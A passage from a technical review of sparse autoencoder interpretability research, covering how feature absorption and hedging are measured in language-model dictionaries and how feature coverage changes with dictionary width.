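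The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied greatly between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Those dictionaries used an L1 penalty, and for Llama the researchers also trained TopK dictionaries. Absorption is therefore not limited to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, though these extra dictionaries were too few to compare designs.

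### Why the rate is too low, and blank in late layers

Chanin and colleagues think their rate underestimates absorption, because they wanted to prove that it exists and so counted only the most obvious cases. If two latents share the work of replacing the main one, neither may lead the other by the required 1.0, and the token doesn't count. The calculation also leaves out any token on which the main latent still fires, even at a tenth of its normal strength. The synthetic experiments produced this kind of partial absorption whenever the parent feature's strength varied, and strengths surely vary in a language model.

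The absorption rate also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the spelling information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the letter, so ablating a latent at the word's position after that point changes almost nothing. The researchers believe the dictionary still absorbs features in these later layers, but ablation can't detect it.

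### Measuring shares instead of ablating

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced ablation with arithmetic on the dictionary's own output. The choice of main latents is the same, including the threshold of 0.03. For each token, they then calculate how much of the probe's direction each active latent adds to the reconstruction. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and the probe's direction is $p$, both of length 1, the contribution is $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$. A token can count as absorbed only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the original activation contains. Its score is

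$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p \;+\; \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}.$$

All other tokens score 0, and the dictionary's score is the average over every test token that the probe classifies correctly.

The two measures can disagree. Here are four made-up tokens, each with a total S signal of 10:

| Main latents | Other latents | Absorption rate | SAEBench score |
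|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 from one latent | Counts | 1.00 |
| 0 | 5 from each of two latents | Probably doesn't count | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 from one latent | Doesn't count | 0.60 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 in tiny amounts from many latents | Doesn't count | 0.05 |

The new measure works at every layer and captures shared and partial absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues found to be the usual kinds in some dictionaries. However, it does not provide the evidence from ablation that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies.

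It would also give a flawless dictionary a nonzero score, a weakness that the last row of the table suggests. The formula allows for a minimum cosine similarity and a minimum share, but the published settings, −1 and 0, disable both. Any number of latents may count as absorbing, and negative contributions don't cancel positive ones.

A rough estimate suggests this background could be large. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in absolute value. Suppose 40 unrelated latents fire as strongly as the main one, and half of them overlap slightly with the probe in the positive direction. Those 20 latents together contribute about 0.33. The main latent might contribute 0.6, so a token with no absorption would score about 0.36. Real latents don't fire equally strongly, so the true background could be much smaller, but the score is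 still safer for comparing dictionaries than for estimating the percentage of lost cases.

### Width, sparsity and design

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They also scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, including some for the larger Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma, the results on absorption were:

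| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Width from 4,000 to 65,000 | Worse with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries |
| Width from 16,000 to 1 million (Gemma Scope) | Worse with width, in both the 2B and 9B models |
| L0 from 20 to 1,000 | Less absorption at higher L0 |
| Design, at 65,000 latents | Matryoshka best, the standard L1 design worst |

Matryoshka dictionaries reportedly led by 30 to 40 percent on the clearest tests, including absorption, though the advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. They were only average at reconstruction, so a researcher who chose a design by reconstruction error would have passed over the one with the least absorption.

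The result on width matters most for feature counts, but it could be misleading if wider dictionaries were also sparser, because sparsity increases absorption too. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by training every design and width at six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. TopK dictionaries give the cleanest comparison because their design fixes L0 at the target. Designs with a sparsity penalty can miss their targets, so L0 could still vary with width in the summary of the width results, which averages over all dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200. Chanin and colleagues had also plotted the absorption rate against L0 separately for each width, and wider dictionaries had more absorption there too. The background in the SAEBench score is unlikely to explain the trend, because it depends mainly on the number of active latents, which is about the same at a given L0.

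The effect of training time is less settled. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens, regardless of width. A dictionary with 65,000 latents may need more data than one with 4,000, so some of its extra absorption could come from incomplete training.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but doesn't make latents precise. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a parent's latent fires when its child's latent does. The share rose from 41 percent to 91 percent and then 99 percent as L0 increased. At 99 percent, the parent's latent had become so broad that it also responded to unrelated things. Setting L0 high enough to eliminate missed cases therefore produces false alarms, the same tradeoff between recall and precision that appeared in Gemma Scope.

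Absorption patterns in Pythia-160M differed substantially from those in Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents spelling too weakly for the test to be meaningful. It's also unclear how much the absorption score varies between repeated measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reran several other SAEBench tests on a single dictionary with new random seeds. The typical variation was 0.2 percent of the score for the steadiest tests and, at some settings, 16 to 39 percent for the noisiest. The paper left out absorption because that test diagnoses a single fault, so it gives no estimate of how much the absorption score varies, and small differences between dictionaries deserve caution.

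### A closer look at the absorbing latents

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-examined 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, half TopK and half with an L1 penalty, on 168,964 tokens. They found a more complicated pattern than a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on some words starting with S.

For each letter, the researchers took the most selective latent that fires on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens. It approximately matched the letter in only 5 percent of the 936 dictionary-letter pairs. In 55 percent, it fired on nearly all the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97), but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second position. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the B comes somewhat later. The researchers describe the concept these latents track as roughly "the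 letter near the start".

This weakens the assumption that the human concept is the right standard. If the model has a feature for "B near the start" and none for "starts with B", some of a latent's apparent errors are correct for the feature the model has. The linear probe doesn't settle the question, because it shows that the activations contain enough information to tell B words from others, but not that the model represents "starts with B" as a single feature.

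The same study examined one case in a TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. The main latent for S had a recall of 0.77 and missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, or about 16 percent of all S tokens, and a single latent accounted for 306 of the 486. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of the tokens on which it fires start with S.

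The proof that sparsity favors absorption assumes that the child feature appears only with its parent. The "st" feature appears without its parent almost half the time. Most of the other absorbing latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", which may not share a first letter. Across the 31 dictionaries with absorbing latents, about half of the tokens that activated these latents didn't start with the absorbed letter. The synthetic experiments had already produced partial absorption when a child appeared without its parent in 5 percent of its occurrences. The re-measurement suggests that absorption can occur in a language model even when the child appears without its parent much more often.

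Zhang, Lin and colleagues go further and argue that absorption occurs between two overlapping concepts rather than between a parent and its child. Their main statistic is that for 99.99 percent of absorbing latents, neither the absorbing latent's tokens nor the parent latent's tokens are a subset of the other's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption between a parent and its child would produce the same result. If the "short" latent has fully absorbed "starts with S", the S latent doesn't fire wherever the "short" latent does, so neither set of tokens contains the other even though every "short" starts with S. Absorbing latents' activations on tokens that don't start with the letter are better evidence for their view.

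Absorption was also spread across many latents. In TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. A typical absorbing latent accounted for only about 1 percent of the tokens that the main latent missed. Inspecting only the largest absorbing latent, as in the "short" example, would therefore reveal very little of the loss for most letters.

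The parent latent stays off for different reasons in dictionaries with a sparsity penalty and in TopK dictionaries. With an L1 penalty, a silent latent has an encoder score of zero or less, as in the proof. In TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 20, the parent latent's score was still positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only the child's latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. It stayed off because other latents had higher scores. In dictionaries with an L0 of 80 or more, the parent latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so letting slightly more latents fire wouldn't have switched it on.

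### Misses that aren't absorption

Across the dictionaries in the same study, an average of only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed counted as absorbed. Many of the rest were words in other languages, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". The B latent missed 84 of these verbs that the probe classified correctly, but only one of the 84 was absorbed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model only weakly encodes the first letter of such words.

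A dictionary's recall is a poor guide to its absorption. Across the 36 dictionaries, the correlation between the share of tokens missed and the absorption rate was only 0.15. Counting only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95. Some very sparse dictionaries with an L1 penalty had no real latent for a letter, so they missed many tokens without another latent taking its place. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that a dictionary represents a letter well or that it barely represents it. *Tree SAE* (2026) addresses this by treating a letter as represented only if F1 exceeds 0.4.

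The high correlation also helps answer the objection that the absorption rate depends on a trained probe. The second count needs labels to decide which latents go with a letter, but it uses no probe direction or ablation, and it ranks the dictionaries in nearly the same order. The probe therefore doesn't seem to be the reason some dictionaries absorb much more than others. Both tests need labels, however, which limits them to concepts that people can already define.

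### Beyond spelling

Spelling is a narrow basis for conclusions about all concepts. Word tokens have exactly one first letter, letters are common, and each parent has a huge number of children, whereas a concept such as "European country" has a few dozen children, and a text can mention several at once. The spelling prompts are also unlike the ordinary text the dictionaries were trained on.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested lists of words such as weekdays and months, which belong to the broader group "time". The lists had their own latents, but for 60 percent of the pairs of list and group, the list's latent lay outside the group's latent. The figure was 13 percent when they replaced the list with random words from the group. Latents for specific kinds of time thus tend to fire separately from the general one, as absorption would predict. The comparison doesn't show whether the specific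 latents carry the direction for "time", so it is weaker evidence than that for "short".

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and extended the test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Their results raise a different difficulty for the absorption rate, which assumes that a concept has one main latent, or a few, and that other latents fire in place of these in some cases. In Mistral-7B, the months form a ring that needs at least two dimensions, and the researchers identified 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 percent of the activation of these 77 on month names. When a concept is spread over dozens of latents, it's hard to say whether the dictionary has absorbed it or merely divided it up.

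Other work is broader but doesn't isolate absorption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* checks single latents against 216 two-letter prefixes, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the classification of living things. It measures how well one latent identifies a category, which doesn't separate absorbed cases from other misses. Zhang and colleagues' family-level measure in *HiPACE* tests whether a family of words shares a direction, so it doesn't count missed cases.

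The newer score is now a routine check. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) used it to test whether existing dictionaries still work after pruning removes up to half of a model's weights to reduce the compute needed to run it. The paper applied the score at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, including those where the ablation version can't be used, and to Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-70M. The models in these studies have at most 9 billion parameters, so absorption may not follow the same trends in the much larger models now in use.

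### What a silent latent can tell a researcher

Low recall weakens researchers' claims that a concept is absent from a text or from the dictionary. For example, if 10 percent of tokens start with S and the S latent with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76 does not fire on a token, the chance that the token starts with S falls only to about 2.6 percent. With perfect recall, it would fall to zero.

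Longer text doesn't necessarily make a concept easier to detect, because absorption isn't random. Latent 6510 will probably miss "short" every time, so a text that kept repeating that word could go undetected however long it was. If the latent instead missed 23 percent of cases at random, the chance of missing five S words in a row would be less than one in a thousand. For a concept like deception, the absorbed cases would be particular kinds of deception, and someone who had tested the latent only on other kinds wouldn't know that it missed them.

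Failing to find a latent for a concept is also weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the concept. About 79 latents share the absorbed cases of a single letter, so the dictionary can represent the letter's direction on many tokens where no single latent tracks it. A failed search is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the linear probes found first-letter information that no latent in any of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched.

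Finding a latent for a concept doesn't guarantee control over that concept. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B names by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual strength. In the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this worked well on average, but it had a full effect on some tokens and none on others. Where another latent has absorbed the letter, the main latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero has no effect.

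## Measuring hedging in language models

Hedging is harder to measure than absorption because a hedged latent may fire on exactly the right inputs and be wrong only in its direction. When Chanin and colleagues first described hedging in a forum post, they said its exact amount is hard to measure without true directions for comparison. They looked instead for an effect that hedging should have when a dictionary grows.

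### Adding latents to a trained dictionary

If a dictionary gains a latent for a missing feature, mixing that feature into an old latent no longer reduces squared error. The old latent should then lose that component, so its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Without hedging, adding latents should leave the old decoder directions unchanged.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues turned this prediction into a score, the hedging degree. They train a dictionary with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. Then they add $N = 64$ latents with small random starting weights and train for another 250 million tokens. A copy without the additions trains on the same tokens, so ordinary further training affects both versions. Let $\delta_i$ be the decoder direction of old latent $i$ in the extended dictionary minus its direction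 in the copy, with both directions at length 1. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big).$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that the 64 new decoder directions can express, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The random term corrects for the overlap that any change, whatever its cause, has with any 64 directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, projecting a change in a random direction onto the span of 64 directions keeps about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or one sixth, of its length. Subtracting that share should leave a score near zero when there is no hedging.

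In the one-latent calculation, the best latent had a component of 0.957 along the parent and 0.290 along the child. If a second latent takes over the child and the first returns to the pure parent direction, the first latent moves by 0.293, with a component of magnitude 0.290 along the child.

The hedging degree rose with the number of added latents, $N$, until $N$ reached about 250, and the researchers chose $N = 64$, near the middle of the curve. With 2,304 or more new latents, the hedging degree would be zero, because the new directions and the random ones would both span the whole space. Hedging degrees are therefore useful only when compared at the same $N$.

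### Results by width, sparsity and design

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with some dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Dictionary widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was especially high at 4,096 latents and below. It fell steeply as width increased but did not reach zero even at 65,536.

The theory predicts this trend, but the score exaggerates it. Sixty-four new latents add 50 percent to a dictionary of 128 latents and 0.1 percent to one of 65,536. Suppose that each new latent removes a component of 0.3 from exactly one old latent, whatever the width. The average loss per old latent is then 0.15 in the narrow dictionary and 0.0003 in the wide one, although the blending per missing feature is the same. The new latents in a wide dictionary also probably capture rarer features, which leave smaller traces. A low score at 65,536 latents shows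 that the next 64 features were barely present in the average latent, but all the features still missing could together add up to much more.

Sparsity mattered much less. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only BatchTopK dictionaries with a very low L0 showed clearly more hedging. This fits *Sparse but Wrong*, which describes features blending under tight sparsity limits. The choice of layer also made no large difference.

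BatchTopK dictionaries scored higher than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty suppresses some of the blending between positively correlated features, as it did in their synthetic runs. But the BatchTopK dictionaries also had fewer active latents on average (25, against about 50 for the L1 ones) and trained with a learning rate about four times as high. The higher learning rate could itself make decoder directions move further.

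### The stylesheet latent

The researchers also trained an L1 dictionary with 8,192 latents, added one latent, and continued training as before, both with and without the new latent. The new latent fires on references in HTML code to CSS files, which control how a web page looks. They then measured how far each old latent had moved along the new latent's direction.

The old latent that lost the most was number 3094, which responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mainly for stylesheets, but also for other files. One of the latent's strongest examples links to a manifest, a file that describes a web application. The latent for this general concept had contained part of the specific concept of stylesheets. Adding the stylesheet latent raised the count by one but changed the meaning of two entries.

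The example illustrates hedging convincingly, but it is a weak measurement. Some latent among 8,192 will always have the largest loss, and Chanin and colleagues judged by eye that its meaning fits. A dictionary also reconstructs one token at a time, so a real parent and child must both be present in the activations for the same token. The top examples show only that the two latents respond to the same kind of code, not that both features are present on the same token. A stronger test would list the largest losses for hundreds of added latents and count how many involve related concepts.

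### What else can move a decoder direction

Chanin and colleagues measure decoder directions because they argue that absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder. If so, any change in the old decoder beyond the random baseline must come from hedging.

The premise holds in the proof about $\delta$ and in the synthetic runs that matched it, though Shi and colleagues caution that the proof covers only a simplified case. Even if the premise also holds in language models, it rules out absorption as a cause of decoder changes but not other causes.

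Splitting is another cause. Suppose an old latent fires on words that begin with L, and the network represents capital and lowercase L as two equally common features at right angles. The latent's decoder direction lies halfway between them. If a new latent takes the lowercase words, the old one turns towards the capital-L feature and loses a component of 0.71 along the new direction, more than twice the loss in the hedging example. Whether the original latent wrongly blended two features or correctly detected "starts with L" is a matter of definition, and the hedging degree doesn't distinguish the two.

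The random baseline may also be too low. Language-model activations vary far more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and the changes in the old ones probably lie mostly along the same high-variance directions. If they all lay within 576 dimensions, a quarter of the space, a random change would have a third of its length along the 64 new latents instead of a sixth. The score would then be positive even without hedging. Projecting the changes onto latents from another dictionary for the same layer would give a fairer baseline.

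Absorption can make the score too low instead. If the new latent absorbs the parent, its decoder points halfway between parent and child. In the one-latent example, the old latent still loses 0.290 of the child, but only 0.175 of its change lies along the new latent. Because absorption is more common in wide dictionaries, it would probably make hedging there look smaller than it is.

Finally, the formula uses the length of each projection and ignores its sign. That suits hedging, which can be positive or negative, but the score doesn't distinguish an old latent that loses a component from one that gains it. The CSS test kept the sign, and the same calculation over all 64 new latents would check the theory more directly. The evidence from language models therefore shows that old latents change when a dictionary grows and that the change follows the new latents' directions, but how much of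 the change is hedging remains uncertain.

### Why matching encoder and decoder directions prove little

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues used a shortcut to try to show that hedging didn't explain their results on families of nouns in Pythia-160M. They compared the encoder and decoder directions of the main latent for each of 50 families. The median cosine similarity was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.59. They concluded that the latents were clean.

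Their conclusion depends on describing hedging as a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. According to Chanin and colleagues, hedging affects both alike, so it should produce a high similarity between them. In the one-latent calculation, which assumed tied weights, the similarity is exactly 1 even though the latent is a blend of features.

The comparison is more informative about absorption, which affects the encoder and decoder differently. For the parent's latent in the proof about $\delta$, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. It falls to 0.71 at full absorption, and a value of 0.94 corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.36$. But an encoder may also differ from its decoder for harmless reasons, such as canceling interference from overlapping features.

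Zhang and colleagues also defined a hedge score, 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity, and repeated one of their analyses while controlling for it. The correlation they wanted to explain stayed at +0.43. This rules out encoder-decoder mismatch as the explanation but doesn't test whether blending explains the correlation. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since a median similarity of 0.94 implies a median hedge score of 0.06, but the paper gives 0.014.

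### Do the usual quality scores detect blending?

Measuring the hedging degree requires training every dictionary further, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually rely on scores that need less, such as those in SAEBench. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether nine of these scores track polysemanticity, the degree to which latents mix concepts.

They had no true concepts to compare with, so they tested the scores against their theory. If purity trades off against sparsity and reconstruction error, the lowest achievable polysemanticity can only fall or stay the same as a dictionary is allowed more active latents and more error. They therefore compared pairs of dictionaries in which one had no more active latents and no more error than the other, and strictly less of at least one. By their criterion, the more efficient dictionary should be more polysemantic. The violation rate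 is the share of such pairs that a score ranks the other way. It would be 0 for a faithful score and 0.5 for a random one. They also computed a rank correlation across all the dictionaries, which should be close to +1.

The dictionaries were existing ones for Gemma, with TopK or L1 training. These are the results for five of the nine scores:

| Score | Violation rate, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Violation rate, L1 | Rank correlation, L1 |
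|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

None of the nine scores clearly passes. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents identify a known concept, came closest on the TopK dictionaries but did badly on the L1 ones. Automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires, did worst on both. It takes the most computation of the nine, and simpler baselines did better.

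A weakness of the criterion is that the theory concerns the best possible dictionary at each level of sparsity and error, while the test compares trained dictionaries. A badly trained dictionary can simultaneously use more latents, make larger errors and mix more concepts. Even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would then violate the criterion.

Width makes this problem worse. The SAEBench dictionaries come in several widths, and at the same number of active latents a wider dictionary usually has a lower error. Under the criterion, the wider dictionary should then be more polysemantic, but hedging should cause more blending in the narrower one, so a score that detected hedging perfectly would fail. This may explain part of the result for automated interpretation, since Shi and colleagues note that its score improved with width in every SAEBench design. The violation rate of 0.99 is also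 too consistent to be noise, and the score seems to track something that improves along with reconstruction.

There are independent reasons to distrust the automated interpretation score. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If directions that training has barely changed score nearly as well, the score is not much use for judging whether the learned directions are blends.

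Tests on synthetic data raise similar doubts about other scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two scores that measure the effect of removing a concept's latents got worse during training when the test removed 500 latents. On one of them, a dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Sparse probing was more reliable, but it can miss blending. At its standard setting, accuracy was above 0.99 for dictionaries whose average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A blended latent can still separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it, so it gets a perfect score on a detection test.

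The same study couldn't check automated interpretation against known features, because synthetic features have no meaning that words could describe. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is only a necessary condition under simplifying assumptions. No one has yet shown that a score that takes little compute can measure hedging in real dictionaries.

### When the network itself blends

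All of these measurements treat a blended latent as an error, but as Shi and colleagues point out, it isn't one if the network itself merges the features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether networks do this. It examines how correlations between words affect how a small network stores them.

Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. It compressed each list into a few hundred dimensions or more and then reconstructed it. With more words than dimensions, the words' directions overlap and interfere. They found that this interference, which earlier work mostly treated as noise to minimize, can help when words tend to appear together. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so "December" in a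 passage raised the reconstructed value of "Christmas". If all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost canceled.

The overlap depended on how much the network had to compress. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. Near 10,000 dimensions, where compression is no longer necessary, words should have directions at right angles to each other.

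Hedging is hard to detect from a single dictionary. In the one-latent calculation, hedging produced a cosine similarity of 0.290 between the latent and a child feature at right angles to its parent. A perfectly accurate latent would have the same cosine similarity if the network placed the parent and child directions 73 degrees apart. The sign doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because positive correlation between the features causes both.

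The hedging degree partly avoids this difficulty because it measures how existing latents change when new ones are added to the dictionary. Adding latents doesn't alter the network, so an old latent that moves can't match the same direction in the network both before and after the addition. At least one of its two versions is therefore wrong, however the network arranges its features.

This argument doesn't show which version is wrong, because the wider dictionary may have either separated two features that the narrow one blended or split a single feature that the narrow one represented correctly. This second kind of splitting lowered the loss on Makelov and colleagues' two-feature data.

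A network can also keep features distinct when their directions overlap. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, no two months had directions at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The objection therefore fails for such features, because a dictionary that used one latent for two months would discard information that the network keeps.

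It does better for rarer words. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but it reached an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real passages, which also contained related words. The context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles". Here the network relies largely on a group of associated words, so a latent that blends them may describe the network better than a separate "Beatles" latent would. However, these networks only compress word lists. A language model also has to compute with its features, so it may benefit more from keeping them separate.

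As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, training on reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Most correlated features sometimes occur apart, and for those an intervention could help show whether the network treats them as separate. For the "rel" latent, a researcher could change only the stylesheet component of the activations and check whether the model's predictions about stylesheets change while its predictions about other linked files stay the same. If so, the network treats the two as separate, and the blended latent is an artifact of the narrower dictionary.

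## Counts and coverage across dictionary sizes

Hedging should give way to absorption as a dictionary widens, and a small example shows how this affects the feature count. Suppose a network represents "animal" on 25 percent of tokens. It also represents ten species, such as "dog" and "horse", each on 2 percent of tokens and never two on the same token. The remaining 5 percent are tokens for other animals. All eleven features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles to each other.

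A dictionary with one latent, no bias and tied weights will hedge. The latent with the lowest squared error has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with "animal" and 0.08 with each species. It fires on every animal and on nothing else, so it looks like a clean "animal" latent. The dictionary represents one of the eleven features, with a small error in its direction.

With eleven latents and full absorption, the count is right. Each species has a latent that fires on all its cases, with a decoder direction halfway between "animal" and the species. The eleventh latent points exactly along "animal" but fires only on tokens with other animals, which are 5 percent of all tokens. It never fires wrongly, but its recall is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. A coverage test that requires an F1 above 0.6 would mark "animal" as missing.

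Losing the dictionary's most general concept, "animal", would barely show in a plot of coverage against width. If each added latent absorbs one species, the "animal" latent still passes after seven species (F1 of 0.61) and fails after eight (0.53). Coverage rises from one concept to eight, stays at eight for one step when "animal" drops out, and then rises to ten.

### Coverage and frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

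Anthropic ran the first large coverage tests in its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides the London boroughs, it tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, it checked whether a dictionary had a latent and compared the result with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data.

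Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent roughly coincided for all three widths. They concluded that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

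The number of live latents predicted coverage of these concepts well. But the lists contained only specific things, which are the children in a hierarchy and gain from extra width. The test also accepted a latent for any subset of a concept. In the animal example, a latent for dogs would count as covering "animal", so coverage measured this way could hardly fall as a dictionary widened. Rising coverage of neon, turnips and Reykjavik is therefore weak evidence about coverage of broad concepts such as "chemical element".

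### Which latents are new and which refine old ones

Some of the extra latents in the two wider Claude dictionaries were finer versions of an existing latent, such as those that split from the "San Francisco" latent. Others, such as a group of earthquake latents, had no nearby counterpart in the narrowest dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called stitching to separate these two cases.

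Stitching adds a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrow dictionary lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information that the narrow dictionary already represents. It is then called a reconstruction latent, and it should replace the related latents in the narrow dictionary, not be added alongside them.

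Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers classified a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrow dictionary. For GPT-2 small, latents below this cutoff tended to reduce the error and latents above it tended to increase it. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they set the cutoff at 0.4.

When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of them, or 43 percent, were novel by this rule. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrow dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. The narrow dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, and the wide dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The other 879 latents resembled ones in the narrow dictionary. If they cover everything that the original 768 did, only about 111 of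 the 768 added latents represent finer versions of old concepts.

Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents cut the error by about 10 percent. They also cite a control in which two dictionaries of width 3,072, trained from different random starting points, shared 94 percent of their latents at the same cutoff, so random variation is probably too small to explain a 43 percent share of novel latents at these small widths.

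Leask and colleagues trained eight GPT-2 dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty, and how many latents fire on each token is informative:

| Width | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

When the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, the error fell by 30 percent while L0, the average number of latents active per token, stayed the same. If widening only added latents for missing features, L0 should have risen. In stitching experiments, adding novel latents did raise L0, but swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it on average, which offset this increase. The swaps lowered L0 because the wider dictionary represented the same information with fewer active latents. Feature splitting and absorption can both have this effect.

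Some reconstruction latents resembled several narrow latents, which suggested that they were combinations of them. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the first one's 49,152 decoder directions, treating each direction as a data point. With 2,304 latents and about four active per direction, the second dictionary explained 55 percent of the variance. It broke the "Albert Einstein" latent down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

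Absorption would produce the capital E component, because a child's latent takes on the parent's direction. The "rugby" latent likewise contained a component for words starting with R. However, the network itself might represent Einstein with a direction close to "scientist", and a dictionary of decoder directions can't distinguish that from a blend the dictionary created. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the analysis covers decoder weights but doesn't test activations or interventions.

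Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task.

### The recovery principle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that a network has a fixed list of $M$ features, that $K$ of them are active on any input, and that each activation vector is exactly the weighted sum of the active features. Its main theorem, the recovery principle, shows that a dictionary whose width $m$ is too small to hold all $M$ features still learns the most common ones as they are, instead of learning blends of them.

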